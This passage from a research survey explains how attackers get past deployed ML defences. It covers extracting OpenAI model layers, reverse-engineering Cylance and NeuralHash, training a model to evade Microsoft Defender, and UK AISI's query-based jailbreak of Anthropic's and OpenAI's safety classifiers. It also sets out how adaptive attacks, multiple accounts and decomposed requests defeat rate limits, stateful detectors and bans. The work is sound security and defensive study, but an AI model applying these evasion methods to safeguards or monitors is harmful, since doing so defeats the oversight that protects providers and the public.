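OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. To keep the parameters secure, the researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models.

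The attacks cost little but needed many queries. Finding the width of ada took up to two million queries, and finding that of a GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million. At 1,000 queries a day, 40 million would take about 110 years, so even a generous rate limit would have stopped the attack if the attacker could not get around it.

Everything before the last layer stayed hidden. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more and no immediate practical use for the part they had. An attacker needs all the layers between the prompt and the answer to calculate gradients for a prompt, so the last layer alone does not allow a white-box attack. The recovered layer may still help future attacks, and its extraction showed that a service can unintentionally leak exact parameters.

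OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response, either to prevent the attack or to make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several options, such as stopping customers from both changing token scores and seeing log-probabilities in the same query, because the attack was ten times cheaper with both. They also suggested adding noise to the scores, though this would make the service somewhat worse for honest customers.

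### Taking apart shipped software

If a company installs its model on customers' machines, an attacker can examine the model directly instead of inferring how it works from its answers. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber described in *Cylance, I Kill You!* how they took apart a copy of an antivirus product that relied heavily on machine learning and studied how it scored files. They found that the model had an unintended bias in favour of one harmless program, and used this to get most of a sample of 384 malicious files past it.

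BlackBerry Cylance, which made the product, denied that the method worked universally. Within days, it said it had fixed the scoring in its cloud service and would soon send new software to customers' machines. A vendor can change its own servers at once, but customers who are slow to update keep running the version the attacker studied.

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known child abuse images before they went to its cloud storage. The system used a model called NeuralHash, which turns a picture into a short code that stays the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture. Apple had already included a version in its operating systems. Later that month, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted it and published *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, a set of instructions for rebuilding it. Others soon produced pairs of unrelated images with the same code.

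Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second, private check on its servers would catch such false matches. The attackers could not copy that check, so they had white-box access to only part of the planned system. Apple later abandoned the plan, so nobody learned how well the second check would have worked.

The Cylance and NeuralHash cases both required skilled people, but no queries that the companies could count. Magika took less skill to obtain because Google had published it, but confirming the match required a few live queries.

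### Buying the product

If a product is hard to take apart, or depends on a cloud service that the attacker cannot copy, the attacker can still install the product on their own machine and see how it reacts. This doesn't reveal the parameters, but it does give the attacker the product's real verdicts, often with details that only its owner can see.

Outflank, which makes tools for authorised security testing, trained a small language model to write programs that start malicious code without setting off alerts in Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a product that watches computers for malicious activity. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* describes how the company's researcher Kyle Avery trained the model, Dante-7B, from an open-weight coding model with 7 billion parameters.

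Avery first trained the model on about 53,000 examples, most of them answers to programming problems. He then switched to reinforcement learning. The model earned some reward if its program worked on an unprotected machine, and more if the program triggered few or minor alerts from Defender. Outflank left out the few examples that already evaded Defender, so the model had to learn evasion by trial and error.

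The first stage cost $250 and the second $1,100, according to Avery's slides in *Training Specialist Models*. Windows Central, citing the news site Dark Reading, gives a total of $1,500 to $1,600 and says the project took about three months. These figures exclude Avery's time, which probably cost far more than the computing.

The finished model produced a working program that raised no alerts just over 8% of the time. In *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, Mott also cites Dark Reading for Avery's comparison with general-purpose models, in which Anthropic's model succeeded less than 1% of the time and DeepSeek's less than 0.5%. Those were mid-2025 models with no specific training for this task.

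An attacker with a private copy of Defender can test programs first and submit only one that works, so an 8% success rate is less of a limitation than it would be with a single untested attempt. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance, eight attempts would give a 49% chance of at least one success. The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but Outflank found that generating eight programs for each prompt improved the results substantially. Avery also stopped training to save money before it had reached a plateau.

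Avery tested files on his own machines, so limits on remote queries did not apply and he could test as fast as the machines allowed. Outflank ran Defender on virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and created a new one for each program it tested. The training used 455 prompts with seven programs each, or 3,185 programs if it went through the prompts once. An outsider who sent that many suspicious files to the jobs page would almost certainly be blocked.

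The private test was still easier than a real attack in one respect, because the 8% is a success rate against one product on a machine that Outflank had set up. A company's network may have other security products, stricter settings and staff who investigate odd behaviour, and a program that raises no alerts on a new virtual machine may not get past all of them.

### Can the vendor notice a private copy?

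Security products often send data back to their vendors, so an attacker's test machine may be less private than it seems. Avery's slides show his tests connected to the security vendor's cloud, so Microsoft could probably have seen some of the alerts, although it might have been difficult to tell a tester's machine from an ordinary infected one.

Huntress, another security company, caught an attacker this way in 2025. The attacker saw one of its advertisements, started a free trial and installed the product on the computer they used for their attacks. Huntress could then watch them search for hacking tools and use AI to automate their work. The company removed its software after 84 minutes, according to Techzine. Huntress says that attackers often download security products to evaluate them, which suggests that most are not exposed like this.

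Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, was similarly lucky while investigating an extortion attempt. The attackers had installed the company's product, Cortex XDR, on a virtual machine to test a tool for disabling it. They had also connected the machine to the victim's network, inadvertently letting the investigators see it. The investigators found copies of the tool and demonstration videos, and identified someone they believe helped develop it. The attempt to bypass Cortex failed.

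Attackers can now automate this kind of testing. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes about a dozen AI agents that wrote malware and tested it against three companies' security products, with each product on its own virtual machine. Sophos says this cut weeks of work to days. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that Sophos linked the operation to ransomware and data theft. The agents worked inside a Sophos customer's network, so the attacker may not have bought any of the products, and Sophos had a better chance of finding the agents.

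### How long a copy stays useful

The table compares the four routes. The entries on cost are rough, because most of the sources do not count the attacker's time.

| Route | What the attacker learns | Cost | Can the defender notice? | Effect of an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train or download a surrogate | Attacks that may work on the target | Nothing for a public model, or thousands of queries to train one | Not if the attacker never queries the target; training queries may look harmless | Often small, unless the new version resists the old attacks |
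| Extract parameters | An exact but small part of the model | $1 to an estimated $8,000 for OpenAI's models in 2024 | Probably, because of the number of queries | The extracted part may be useless as soon as the provider changes models |
| Take apart shipped software | Exact parameters of the parts that run on the customer's machine | Mostly expert time | Not if the attacker works offline | The copy is out of date, but so are customers who have not updated |
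| Buy the product | Its real verdicts and alerts, but usually not its parameters | The product's price, plus about $1,350 of computing in Outflank's case | Sometimes, if the product reports to its maker | The attacker receives the update too, but may have to develop new attacks |

An out-of-date copy can still be useful to an attacker. If the file filter's company retrains its model each week with the same design and nearly the same data, last week's model is probably an excellent surrogate for this week's. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks transferred well even between undefended classifiers that differed more than these two models would. Retraining probably protects the company much more if it includes examples of recent attacks.

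The best evidence on staleness would come from developing attacks on one version of a product and trying them on each later version. *Antares-Smaug* comes close, but it compares versions of one model trained in different ways, not a series of real updates.

A buyer can keep a copy current by installing each update, but some don't. The attackers Unit 42 found were testing against old versions of Cortex, so a successful test might not have shown them how the current version would react. Other attackers pay developers of bypass tools to keep up with changes. Unit 42 found that these developers often sell their tools by subscription and update them regularly.

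## Attacks on systems that punish flagged queries

An attacker who cannot experiment on a copy has to experiment on the live system, where getting blocked may set the attacker back far more than using up a query. If the anonymous outsider sends the jobs page an ordinary CV and then a piece of altered malware, each counts as one query, but the malware gets the sender's address blocked and ends the attack.

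### The cost of a flag

Debenedetti and colleagues replace the query count with a cost:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and each has a base cost c₀, such as a fee. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and each flag adds a cost c_flagged, such as a share of the price of a replacement account. If the system doesn't punish flags, c_flagged is zero and only the query count matters.

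The researchers ran several decision-only attacks on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and counted the flagged queries. The photographs contained nothing forbidden, so the researchers treated a query as flagged if the model still gave the photograph its original label. The first four attacks in the table limit the total change to the photograph and the last two limit the change to each colour value, so the two groups are not comparable.

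| Attack | Limit on | Median queries | Median flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Total change | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | Total change | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Total change | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Total change | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Each colour value | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | Each colour value | 328 | 244 | 74% |

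At least half of the queries were flagged in every case, because these attacks look for the boundary between two labels by testing points on both sides of it. Within each group, the attack that used the fewest queries also had the fewest flags, so researchers who reduced the query count had also reduced the number of flags without trying to.

If each query costs a tenth of a cent and flags cost nothing extra, the first HopSkipJump attack costs $1.75. If each flag also costs the attacker a dollar, the same attack costs about $955.

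Access to the target's scores helps attackers less than usual when the system punishes flagged queries. Attacks that use scores typically start with the forbidden input and gradually improve its score, so the system flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. Attackers who already have a surrogate model avoid these flags, but those who train one on the target's answers will have some queries flagged, because they need examples of what the target blocks as well as what it allows.

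The penalty also depends on how the attacker reaches the model. Someone who buys the file filter as a cloud service is expected to send it malware, because the service exists to find malware, but the same file sent to the jobs page looks like an attack.

### What it costs to avoid flags

Decision-only attacks usually measure the distance to the boundary by repeated halving. If an attacker divides the line between an allowed image and the original into 1,000 steps, halving takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. The attacker could instead start at the allowed end and move one step at a time until the first flag, which takes about 500 queries on average but gets only one flagged. A compromise is to move 32 steps at a time until the first flag, then go back and search the last stretch one step at a time. This takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

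Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt the attacks around these slower searches. The results on ResNet-50 were:

| Attack and search | Reduction in flagged queries | Change in unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, one step at a time | 7.3-fold | 352 times as many |
| OPT, two stages | 4.1-fold | 4.6 times as many |
| Sign-OPT, one step at a time | 1.8-fold | 387 times as many |
| HopSkipJump, one step at a time | 1.6-fold | 1,419 times as many |
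| RayS, one step at a time | 2.4-fold | 3.4 times as many |
| RayS, two stages | 1.8-fold | 8% fewer |

Across all experiments, the adapted attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals, but those that limit the total change made roughly 350 to 1,400 times more unflagged ones. Adapting RayS required far fewer unflagged queries, and its two-stage version made fewer queries of both kinds than the original because it also stops some searches early.

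HopSkipJump gained the least because it spends most of its queries testing random points near the boundary. About half of these points are flagged, and the attacker can't avoid the flagged ones without knowing where the boundary is. The adapted version replaces these tests with OPT's distance measurements, which need many more queries.

The adapted HopSkipJump makes about 611 flagged queries and 1.13 million unflagged ones. At the earlier prices, it costs about $1,745, compared with $955 for the original. It becomes cheaper only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 times as much as a query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the real ratio on social media is between 1,000 and 10,000, so it is unclear whether the adapted attack would be worth using there. The adapted RayS is clearly better than the original, costing about $103 instead of $244.

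They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reduce the median change to about 0.125 per colour value, which is noticeable. The adapted attack needed 311, 79 of them flagged. The detector did not punish flags, so they applied the rules that Meta published for Facebook in 2023, under which an account could not post for a day after seven violations. An attacker who replaced each account at that point would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the adapted one. An attacker could instead wait a day, but an account with ten violations was restricted for 30 days.

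### When ordinary queries cost something too

The adapted attacks treat unflagged queries as almost free. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that this may not hold for a million queries. X, formerly Twitter, allows 2,400 posts a day and, they assume, suspends an account after about ten violations. On that assumption, an ordinary attack would lose an account about every 20 posts.

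Under their assumptions, the original HopSkipJump's 953 flags use up about 95 accounts. The adapted version's flags use up only 61, but its 1.13 million unflagged posts would fill the daily limits of another 470. If the attacker replaces every account that reaches its daily limit, as they also assume, the adapted version needs over five times as many accounts as the original. A flag then uses up only 240 times as much of an account as an ordinary post, far below the ratio of 3,300 at which the adapted attack starts to need fewer accounts than the original. An attacker who can wait about eight days could instead spread the posts over the 61 accounts.

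Salmani and colleagues let the attacker choose a ratio c*, the number of unflagged queries that one flagged query counts as. Their search tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the allowed end of the interval, then repeats this on the part that contains the boundary. If c* is 1, this is ordinary halving. If c* is extremely large, it becomes the one-step-at-a-time search. At a ratio of 1,000, the weighted query count for halving is about 2.5 times that for their search.

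They also keep HopSkipJump's random tests near the boundary, but move them slightly towards the allowed side so that fewer are flagged. The attack then gives the rarer flagged results more weight. The table shows the median change to the photograph that HopSkipJump still needed on one of their classifiers after a fixed number of unflagged queries. Smaller changes are better for the attacker.

| Price ratio | Budget | Original attack | Adapted attack |
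|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

The adaptation hardly matters at a ratio of 2 but halves the change at 100 and 1,000. All four adapted attacks also beat the 2023 version of HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 at ratios of 10,000 and 100,000, and when only flags counted. The 1,400-fold increase in 2023 was therefore mostly due to an inefficient method. Flags still limit the attacker. A budget of 250,000 at a ratio of 1,000 allows at most 250 flags, and even the adapted attack then needed a fairly large change.

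These experiments all used image classifiers. Salmani and colleagues suggest that their search could help with jailbreaks, but expect text to be harder.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published an automated attack on the classifiers protecting two of the best-defended language models. These classifiers are separate models that monitor conversations with the main model and block dangerous ones. The attacker learned only whether the classifier had blocked each query.

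In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) scored answers to questions about biological misuse by checking for specific technical details. Without the attack, the average score was 0% on both systems.

| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model protected | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| Date of the version tested | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
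| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score | 25.5%, or 68% with extra prompting | 75.6% |
| Average of the best scores within 50 queries per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with extra prompting | 94.3% |

The averages leave out empty replies, and the two companies' systems faced slightly different questions, so the scores do not show which was better protected. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks, meaning they worked on questions the researchers had not used to develop them. People had previously spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Anthropic's classifiers and found only one universal jailbreak.

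The $330 and $210 cover only the first part of the cost formula. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a shorter write-up of the work, explains that the researchers developed and ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans. This in effect set c_flagged to zero. The attack caused many flags, and both write-ups say that these would normally lead to bans.

The monetary cost also excludes labour. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. UK AISI withheld some details, so an outsider starting from the published paper would probably need longer. Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers who have less time and make fewer queries.

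The automated attack got past only the classifiers. To stop the main models from refusing, Davies and colleagues used a separate jailbreak that a person had found, although they say such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. They also did not test classifiers whose output for the same input varies a lot at random, which would make one-bit feedback less reliable.

One bit of information per query is enough to break a strong deployed classifier if the attacker can afford the queries and keep access after being flagged. The test provides little evidence about whether an ordinary customer could do both.

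### How many accounts would it take?

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how many queries are flagged and how many flags each account is allowed. The table uses hypothetical values for both. A flagged share of 50% is at the low end of the range for the image attacks, and 10% is deliberately generous to the attacker.

| Flags before a ban | Anthropic, 10% flagged | Anthropic, 50% flagged | OpenAI, 10% flagged | OpenAI, 50% flagged |
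|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,600 | 33,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 660 | 3,300 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 330 | 80 | 400 |

Bans can make a cheap attack expensive, but they add very little to the cost if the threshold is lenient. If a replacement account costs $1, the attack on Anthropic's classifiers would cost $33,330 instead of $330 when half of the queries are flagged and accounts are banned after ten flags. It would cost only $396 when 10% of the queries are flagged and accounts are banned after 1,000 flags.

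An attacker might also redesign the attack to cause fewer flags. If that worked as well as the best image result, a 7.3-fold reduction, 330,000 flags would fall to about 45,000. If the system bans each account after ten flags, the attacker would still need about 4,500 accounts, before counting any extra queries.

These calculations treat every new account as unconnected to the attacker's earlier ones. A company that links the accounts could ban them together, so the attacker would need more accounts or better ways of disguising them. But the attacker has to develop a universal jailbreak only once. The finished jailbreak works on many questions and should cause far fewer flags than its development did, and the attacker could sell it or give it to people who have never been flagged.

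### What the companies have changed

UK AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it. Both companies reproduced it and developed measures specific to it, but UK AISI does not describe those measures. It recommends monitoring many interactions together, because a classifier that judges each one separately will probably remain vulnerable. Anthropic has described a redesigned classifier system, so the 660,000 figure may not apply to its current models.

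Anthropic's broader changes fit this recommendation. With Claude Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company says it aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to detect and stop successful ones quickly, and that retention helps it do this. It also says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cyber safeguards after thousands of hours of testing, though it expects someone to find one eventually.

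Some business customers could not accept the retention rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's alternative for them, a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated monitoring still looks for misuse across sessions and accounts, but it sends warnings to the customer, and Anthropic's staff do not have to review them. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention. This leaves a temporary gap in monitoring, but an anonymous attacker probably could not easily use it without stealing a customer's credentials. Anthropic mentions such thefts as one reason for monitoring.

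OpenAI has made similar changes. It improved GPT-5.6's protection against universal jailbreaks found by automated testing. For GPT-6 Astra, it improved the safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations, and it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more cautiously. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Even without a ban, a flag can therefore make an account less useful for finding or using a jailbreak.

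In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are weak evidence about whether UK AISI's attack would now take more than 800,000 queries, because they measure the main model's refusals, and UK AISI attacked a separate classifier for biological misuse.

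## Rate limits and detection across many queries

UK AISI advises monitoring many interactions together, which makes sense because the attacks it tested are long searches. A thousand slightly different versions of a file look suspicious even if any one of them may look harmless. Companies have three main defences against such searches. A rate limit slows an attacker regardless of what they send. A ban blocks the account, address or payment card by which the company recognises someone. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones, so it can recognise the search itself.

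### What a rate limit does

If an attack needs Q queries, the service accepts r queries a day from each identity, and the attacker has m identities, the attack takes T days:

T = Q / (r · m)

The table applies this to three attacks from earlier sections. The last column uses the 2019 per-user limit for Google's image service, as reported in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019).

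| Attack | Queries | 1,000 a day, one identity | 1,000 a day, 100 identities | 1,800 a minute, one identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | 1.8 years | 6.6 days | 6 hours |
| Label-only image attack from 2018 | 2.7 million | 7.4 years | 27 days | 25 hours |
| Finding the width of a GPT-3.5 model | 40 million | 110 years | 1.1 years | 15 days |

A company has to set the limit high enough for its busiest honest customers. Google's limit allowed about 2.6 million queries a day, which barely slows most attacks. The jobs page could limit each address to three files a day without annoying many applicants. But even a limit of 1,000 queries a day wouldn't stop an attack that needs only 13, the median for successful attacks on the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro.

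The formula holds only if the company counts each identity separately and all the identities stay active. Bans can break the second condition, but something has to trigger them.

### How stateful detection works

A stateful detector for the file filter would handle each new file in four steps:

1. Store a compact description of the file.
2. Compare the description with those of earlier files.
3. Check whether the similarity exceeds a threshold.
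4. Respond, for example by refusing to answer or by banning the account.

Chen and colleagues built an early detector of this kind for CIFAR-10 images. A small neural network turned each image into 256 numbers, so that an image and a slightly rotated or brightened copy got similar numbers. The detector measured the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar queries from the same account, and banned the account if that distance was too small. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

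Without modification, the 2018 label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues made 325,200 queries on average and set off the detector 6,377 times. The Boundary Attack made 14,720 queries and set it off 288 times. The detector caught both attacks about once every 51 queries, which is as often as it can, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears the account's history after each detection.

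Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguised their queries, for example by changing the images' brightness. The best disguise used a neural network trained to make images look different to the detector but not to the classifier. With this disguise, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and set off the detector 97 times, so the attacker would need about 97 accounts.

An attacker with one account who somehow knew when the next detection was coming could avoid a ban by waiting for the stored queries to expire. With a storage period of 100 hours, 97 waits would take 404 days. If the detector instead kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could mix in enough ordinary images to push out the incriminating ones, but this would raise the cost of the attack from about $20 to $1,500.

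However, this detector treats each account separately. An attacker with spare accounts can continue the same search from a new one, where the detector has no record of the earlier queries.

### Blacklight and the three-year estimate

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) tested attackers who continue after being caught. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and persistent attackers succeeded 78–100% of the time.

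Their own detector, Blacklight, instead compares each query with the stored queries from all accounts, so opening a new account does not clear the attacker's query history. It also rejects similar queries rather than banning accounts, because attackers can replace accounts and a wrongful ban harms an honest customer.

Blacklight fingerprints each image by rounding its colour values, dividing it into thousands of overlapping strips, hashing each strip with a one-way function, and keeping 50 of the hashes. A small change to the image affects only some of the strips, so two versions of one photograph usually have similar fingerprints. Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of an earlier query.

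The scrambling uses a secret random value, which the company replaces whenever it empties the store. An attacker who knows the whole design still cannot predict which 50 numbers Blacklight will keep. This secret resembles a cryptographic key much more than a model's parameters do.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four image classifiers, with up to 100,000 queries each. None succeeded when Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images.

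The three-year estimate comes from a further test on CIFAR-10. The attacker stopped at each rejection and resumed after the company emptied the store, which the researchers assumed would happen once a day. HopSkipJump, the fastest attack, needed an average of 1,125 queries and 1,092 resets, which would take about three years. For this attacker, Blacklight worked like a rate limit of about one query a day across all accounts.

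The estimate depends on the reset interval. With hourly resets, the same attack would take 45 days. The estimate also assumes the attacker keeps sending the same kind of query and waits after every rejection.

### How adaptive attacks beat these detectors

An attacker whose query is rejected learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted six existing attacks to use this information. The attacks used rejections to determine how different their queries had to be, then kept them that far apart while continuing the search. The attacker did not know which detector the service used, or whether it used one at all.

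Besides Blacklight, they tested PIHA, which also compares images across all accounts, and IIoT-SDA, which looks for similar malware within one account. The table shows the highest attack success rate for each kind of access, followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks. It mixes targeted and untargeted attacks.

| Detector and task | Labels only, unadapted | Labels only, adapted | Scores, adapted |
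|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 99% (1,540) |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 93% (1,006) | 100% (10,551) |
| Blacklight, faces | 0% | 98% (167) | 100% (7,719) |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 0% | 100% (1,892) | 92% (8,578) |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 91% (210) | 100% (675) | 100% (615) |

HopSkipJump gives the most direct comparison with the three-year estimate. The adapted version succeeded against Blacklight on 82% of CIFAR-10 images with an average of 1,615 queries, which take less than a minute at 1,800 queries a minute.

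Part of the improvement came from continuing after the first rejection, which is where the unadapted attacks stopped. When SurFree, another label-only attack, tried a different query after each rejection, its success rate against Blacklight rose from 0% to between 71% and 93%, depending on the images, even though it did not adjust to the detector's rule.

Blacklight did better when the attacker saw only labels and wanted one particular wrong answer. On ImageNet, the two adapted attacks of this kind succeeded half the time and needed about 28,000 and 38,000 queries. Still, Feng and colleagues estimate that the detector added at most about $18 to the cost of a successful attack.

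The malware result calls for more caution because IIoT-SDA treats a program's bytes as an image, and an attack that succeeds on the image may still break the program.

Feng and colleagues succeeded against the 2019 detector at least 98% of the time by spreading ordinary attacks over several accounts, without needing to hide the search. The slowest attack needed 21 accounts and SurFree needed three. Attackers had faced losing 97 accounts partly because attacks in 2019 were inefficient.

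None of these four detectors combines a store shared by all accounts with bans. If one did, an attacker would lose an account with each rejection, so learning from rejections could require many accounts. Honest customers would also lose their accounts whenever the detector rejected their queries by mistake.

These detectors can work on text too. Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight on film reviews against an attack that swaps words for synonyms, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. An adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time, but had to alter a fifth of the words on average.

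### Catching attackers without rejecting customers

A company can catch more attacks by treating more queries as similar, but honest customers also send similar queries. A photographer may submit ten pictures of one wedding, and a software company may scan every new version of its program.

When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, its false-positive rate, the share of honest queries it wrongly flagged, rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service with ten million honest queries a day, that would mean 90,000 wrong rejections instead of 20,000. All the adapted attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

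Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that this trade-off limits detection. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each query to a whole number and flags it if an earlier query gave the same number. Honest queries are spread out, so each usually gets its own number. The attacker starts from an ordinary query and adds random noise with standard deviation β. If the detector reduces each query to one measurement, then

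detection rate ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − false-positive rate)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expression 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) is the probability that the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction, which is enough to change a whole number after rounding.

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 95% of attack queries if β is 0.25, but at most 39% if β is 1. Accepting a false-positive rate of 10% raises the second figure only to 44%. In this model, spreading out the queries helps the attacker much more than accepting more false positives helps the company.

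The published formula for several measurements uses the probability that noise changes all of them. But changing just one is enough to avoid an exact match, so the true limit on detection is lower than the formula gives.

Hooda and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the detection rate achievable by measuring the distance between queries. The limit is nearly 100% when honest queries are much further apart than attack queries. Li and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet photographs were 20 to 380 times further apart than consecutive queries in the attacks they examined, so the proof does not rule out an excellent detector against those attacks.

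The experiments are better evidence of a practical problem. Hooda and colleagues used up to a million images and found that Blacklight and PIHA could catch more attack queries only by flagging more ordinary images. Both did badly on ImageNet once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.01. Adding more noise to avoid detection also gave the attacker a worse estimate of the gradient, but the adaptive attacks by Feng and colleagues show that attackers can often avoid detection and still succeed.

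### Attempts at repair in 2026

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) examines how the model's scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on the last score, which leaves a pattern. A security camera does not choose its frames this way, though they may be very similar to one another. The defender can use the scores even if customers see only labels.

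Lee and colleagues' detector first finds groups of similar queries, using a looser threshold than Blacklight's, then checks the scores for this pattern to remove false alarms. It caught all the attacks in their main tests with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an existing detector. They also report that it withstands the adaptive attack by Feng and colleagues.

This is a real improvement, but 6% is still high for a large service. If the same rate held for customers' ordinary traffic, a company with 100,000 honest customers would wrongly suspect 6,000 of them. The company could use the result to decide whose activity to examine, but probably not to ban people automatically.

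*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies stateful detection to attempts to extract a language model's secret prompt. Asking a chatbot about its guidelines or for more precise wording is ordinary, but a long series of such questions is more suspicious. The paper's detector, AdvGuard, links each query to the most similar earlier query in the session and uses a classifier trained to recognise the patterns of links that attacks produce.

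In tests that included ordinary conversations with several turns, AdvGuard caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.3–3.4% of honest activity. With AdvGuard in place, two attacks that adapted to the model's replies recovered the exact prompt in at most 1% of attempts and met a looser test for leaked passages in at most 9%.

However, Nayan and colleagues assume that all the attacker's queries arrive in one session, and they exclude attackers who combine several accounts. So they did not test an attacker who can open a new account for every few queries.

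### When the company cannot link the queries

Blacklight can detect an attack without identifying who sent each query, because the attacker's images resemble each other. Queries in other attacks may have little in common. In a decomposition attack, for example, someone splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless separately, then combines the answers. Other customers may send the same requests for good reasons.

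In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who split a task into smaller requests and send them through identities that the service cannot connect. They built 91 tasks that language models refuse when asked directly. The tasks required 365 pieces of work, or about four each. They also collected 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces.

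Each defence was allowed to refuse at most 1% of these matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten defences, including one that had exact information about which piece of work each request would provide, either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on their first attempt and every time within two.

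If a defence can refuse only about 1% of honest requests and cannot distinguish an attacker's requests from them, it will refuse only about 1% of the attacker's requests too. All the requests in a four-request task will then get through about 96% of the time (0.99⁴), if the refusals are independent. An attacker who can resend a refused request will succeed more often.

Sun and colleagues proved that whether an attacker with a fixed plan and no retries succeeds depends on how honest customers behave. If honest people who make the same requests as the attacker usually have long-standing accounts, the service can be stricter with new ones. If their accounts are also new, the service can't stop the attacker without turning them away too. Retries remove the advantage of being stricter with new accounts, because the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of retries grows. In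 one experiment, an attacker who learned only from which requests the service allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one with a fixed plan.

One of the defences was based on a method by Brown and colleagues that groups similar conversations across accounts and passes suspicious groups on for closer examination. This does not solve the problem, because several strangers can produce exactly the same group of requests as one attacker. To tell these cases apart, the service would need other evidence about who receives the answers.

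This study deliberately gives the attacker identities with no links that would help a defender connect them. Real accounts may share a payment card, phone number or network address, and an attacker has to spend money or effort to avoid this. Sun and colleagues suggest better identity checks and charges for new identities, but these measures would also make it harder for honest people to use the service anonymously.

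### The chance of success before being caught

Suppose that each attempt to get a file past the filter succeeds with probability p, and that the company catches each failed attempt with probability d. Being caught ends the attack. The attacker succeeds on the first attempt with probability p, on the second with probability (1 − p)(1 − d)p, and so on. Adding these up gives

chance of success before being caught = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

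When both numbers are small, this is close to p / (p + d), so it depends mainly on the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of getting caught. The table uses p = 1%.

| Chance of catching each failure | One identity | Ten independent identities |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 62% |
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | Almost 100% |

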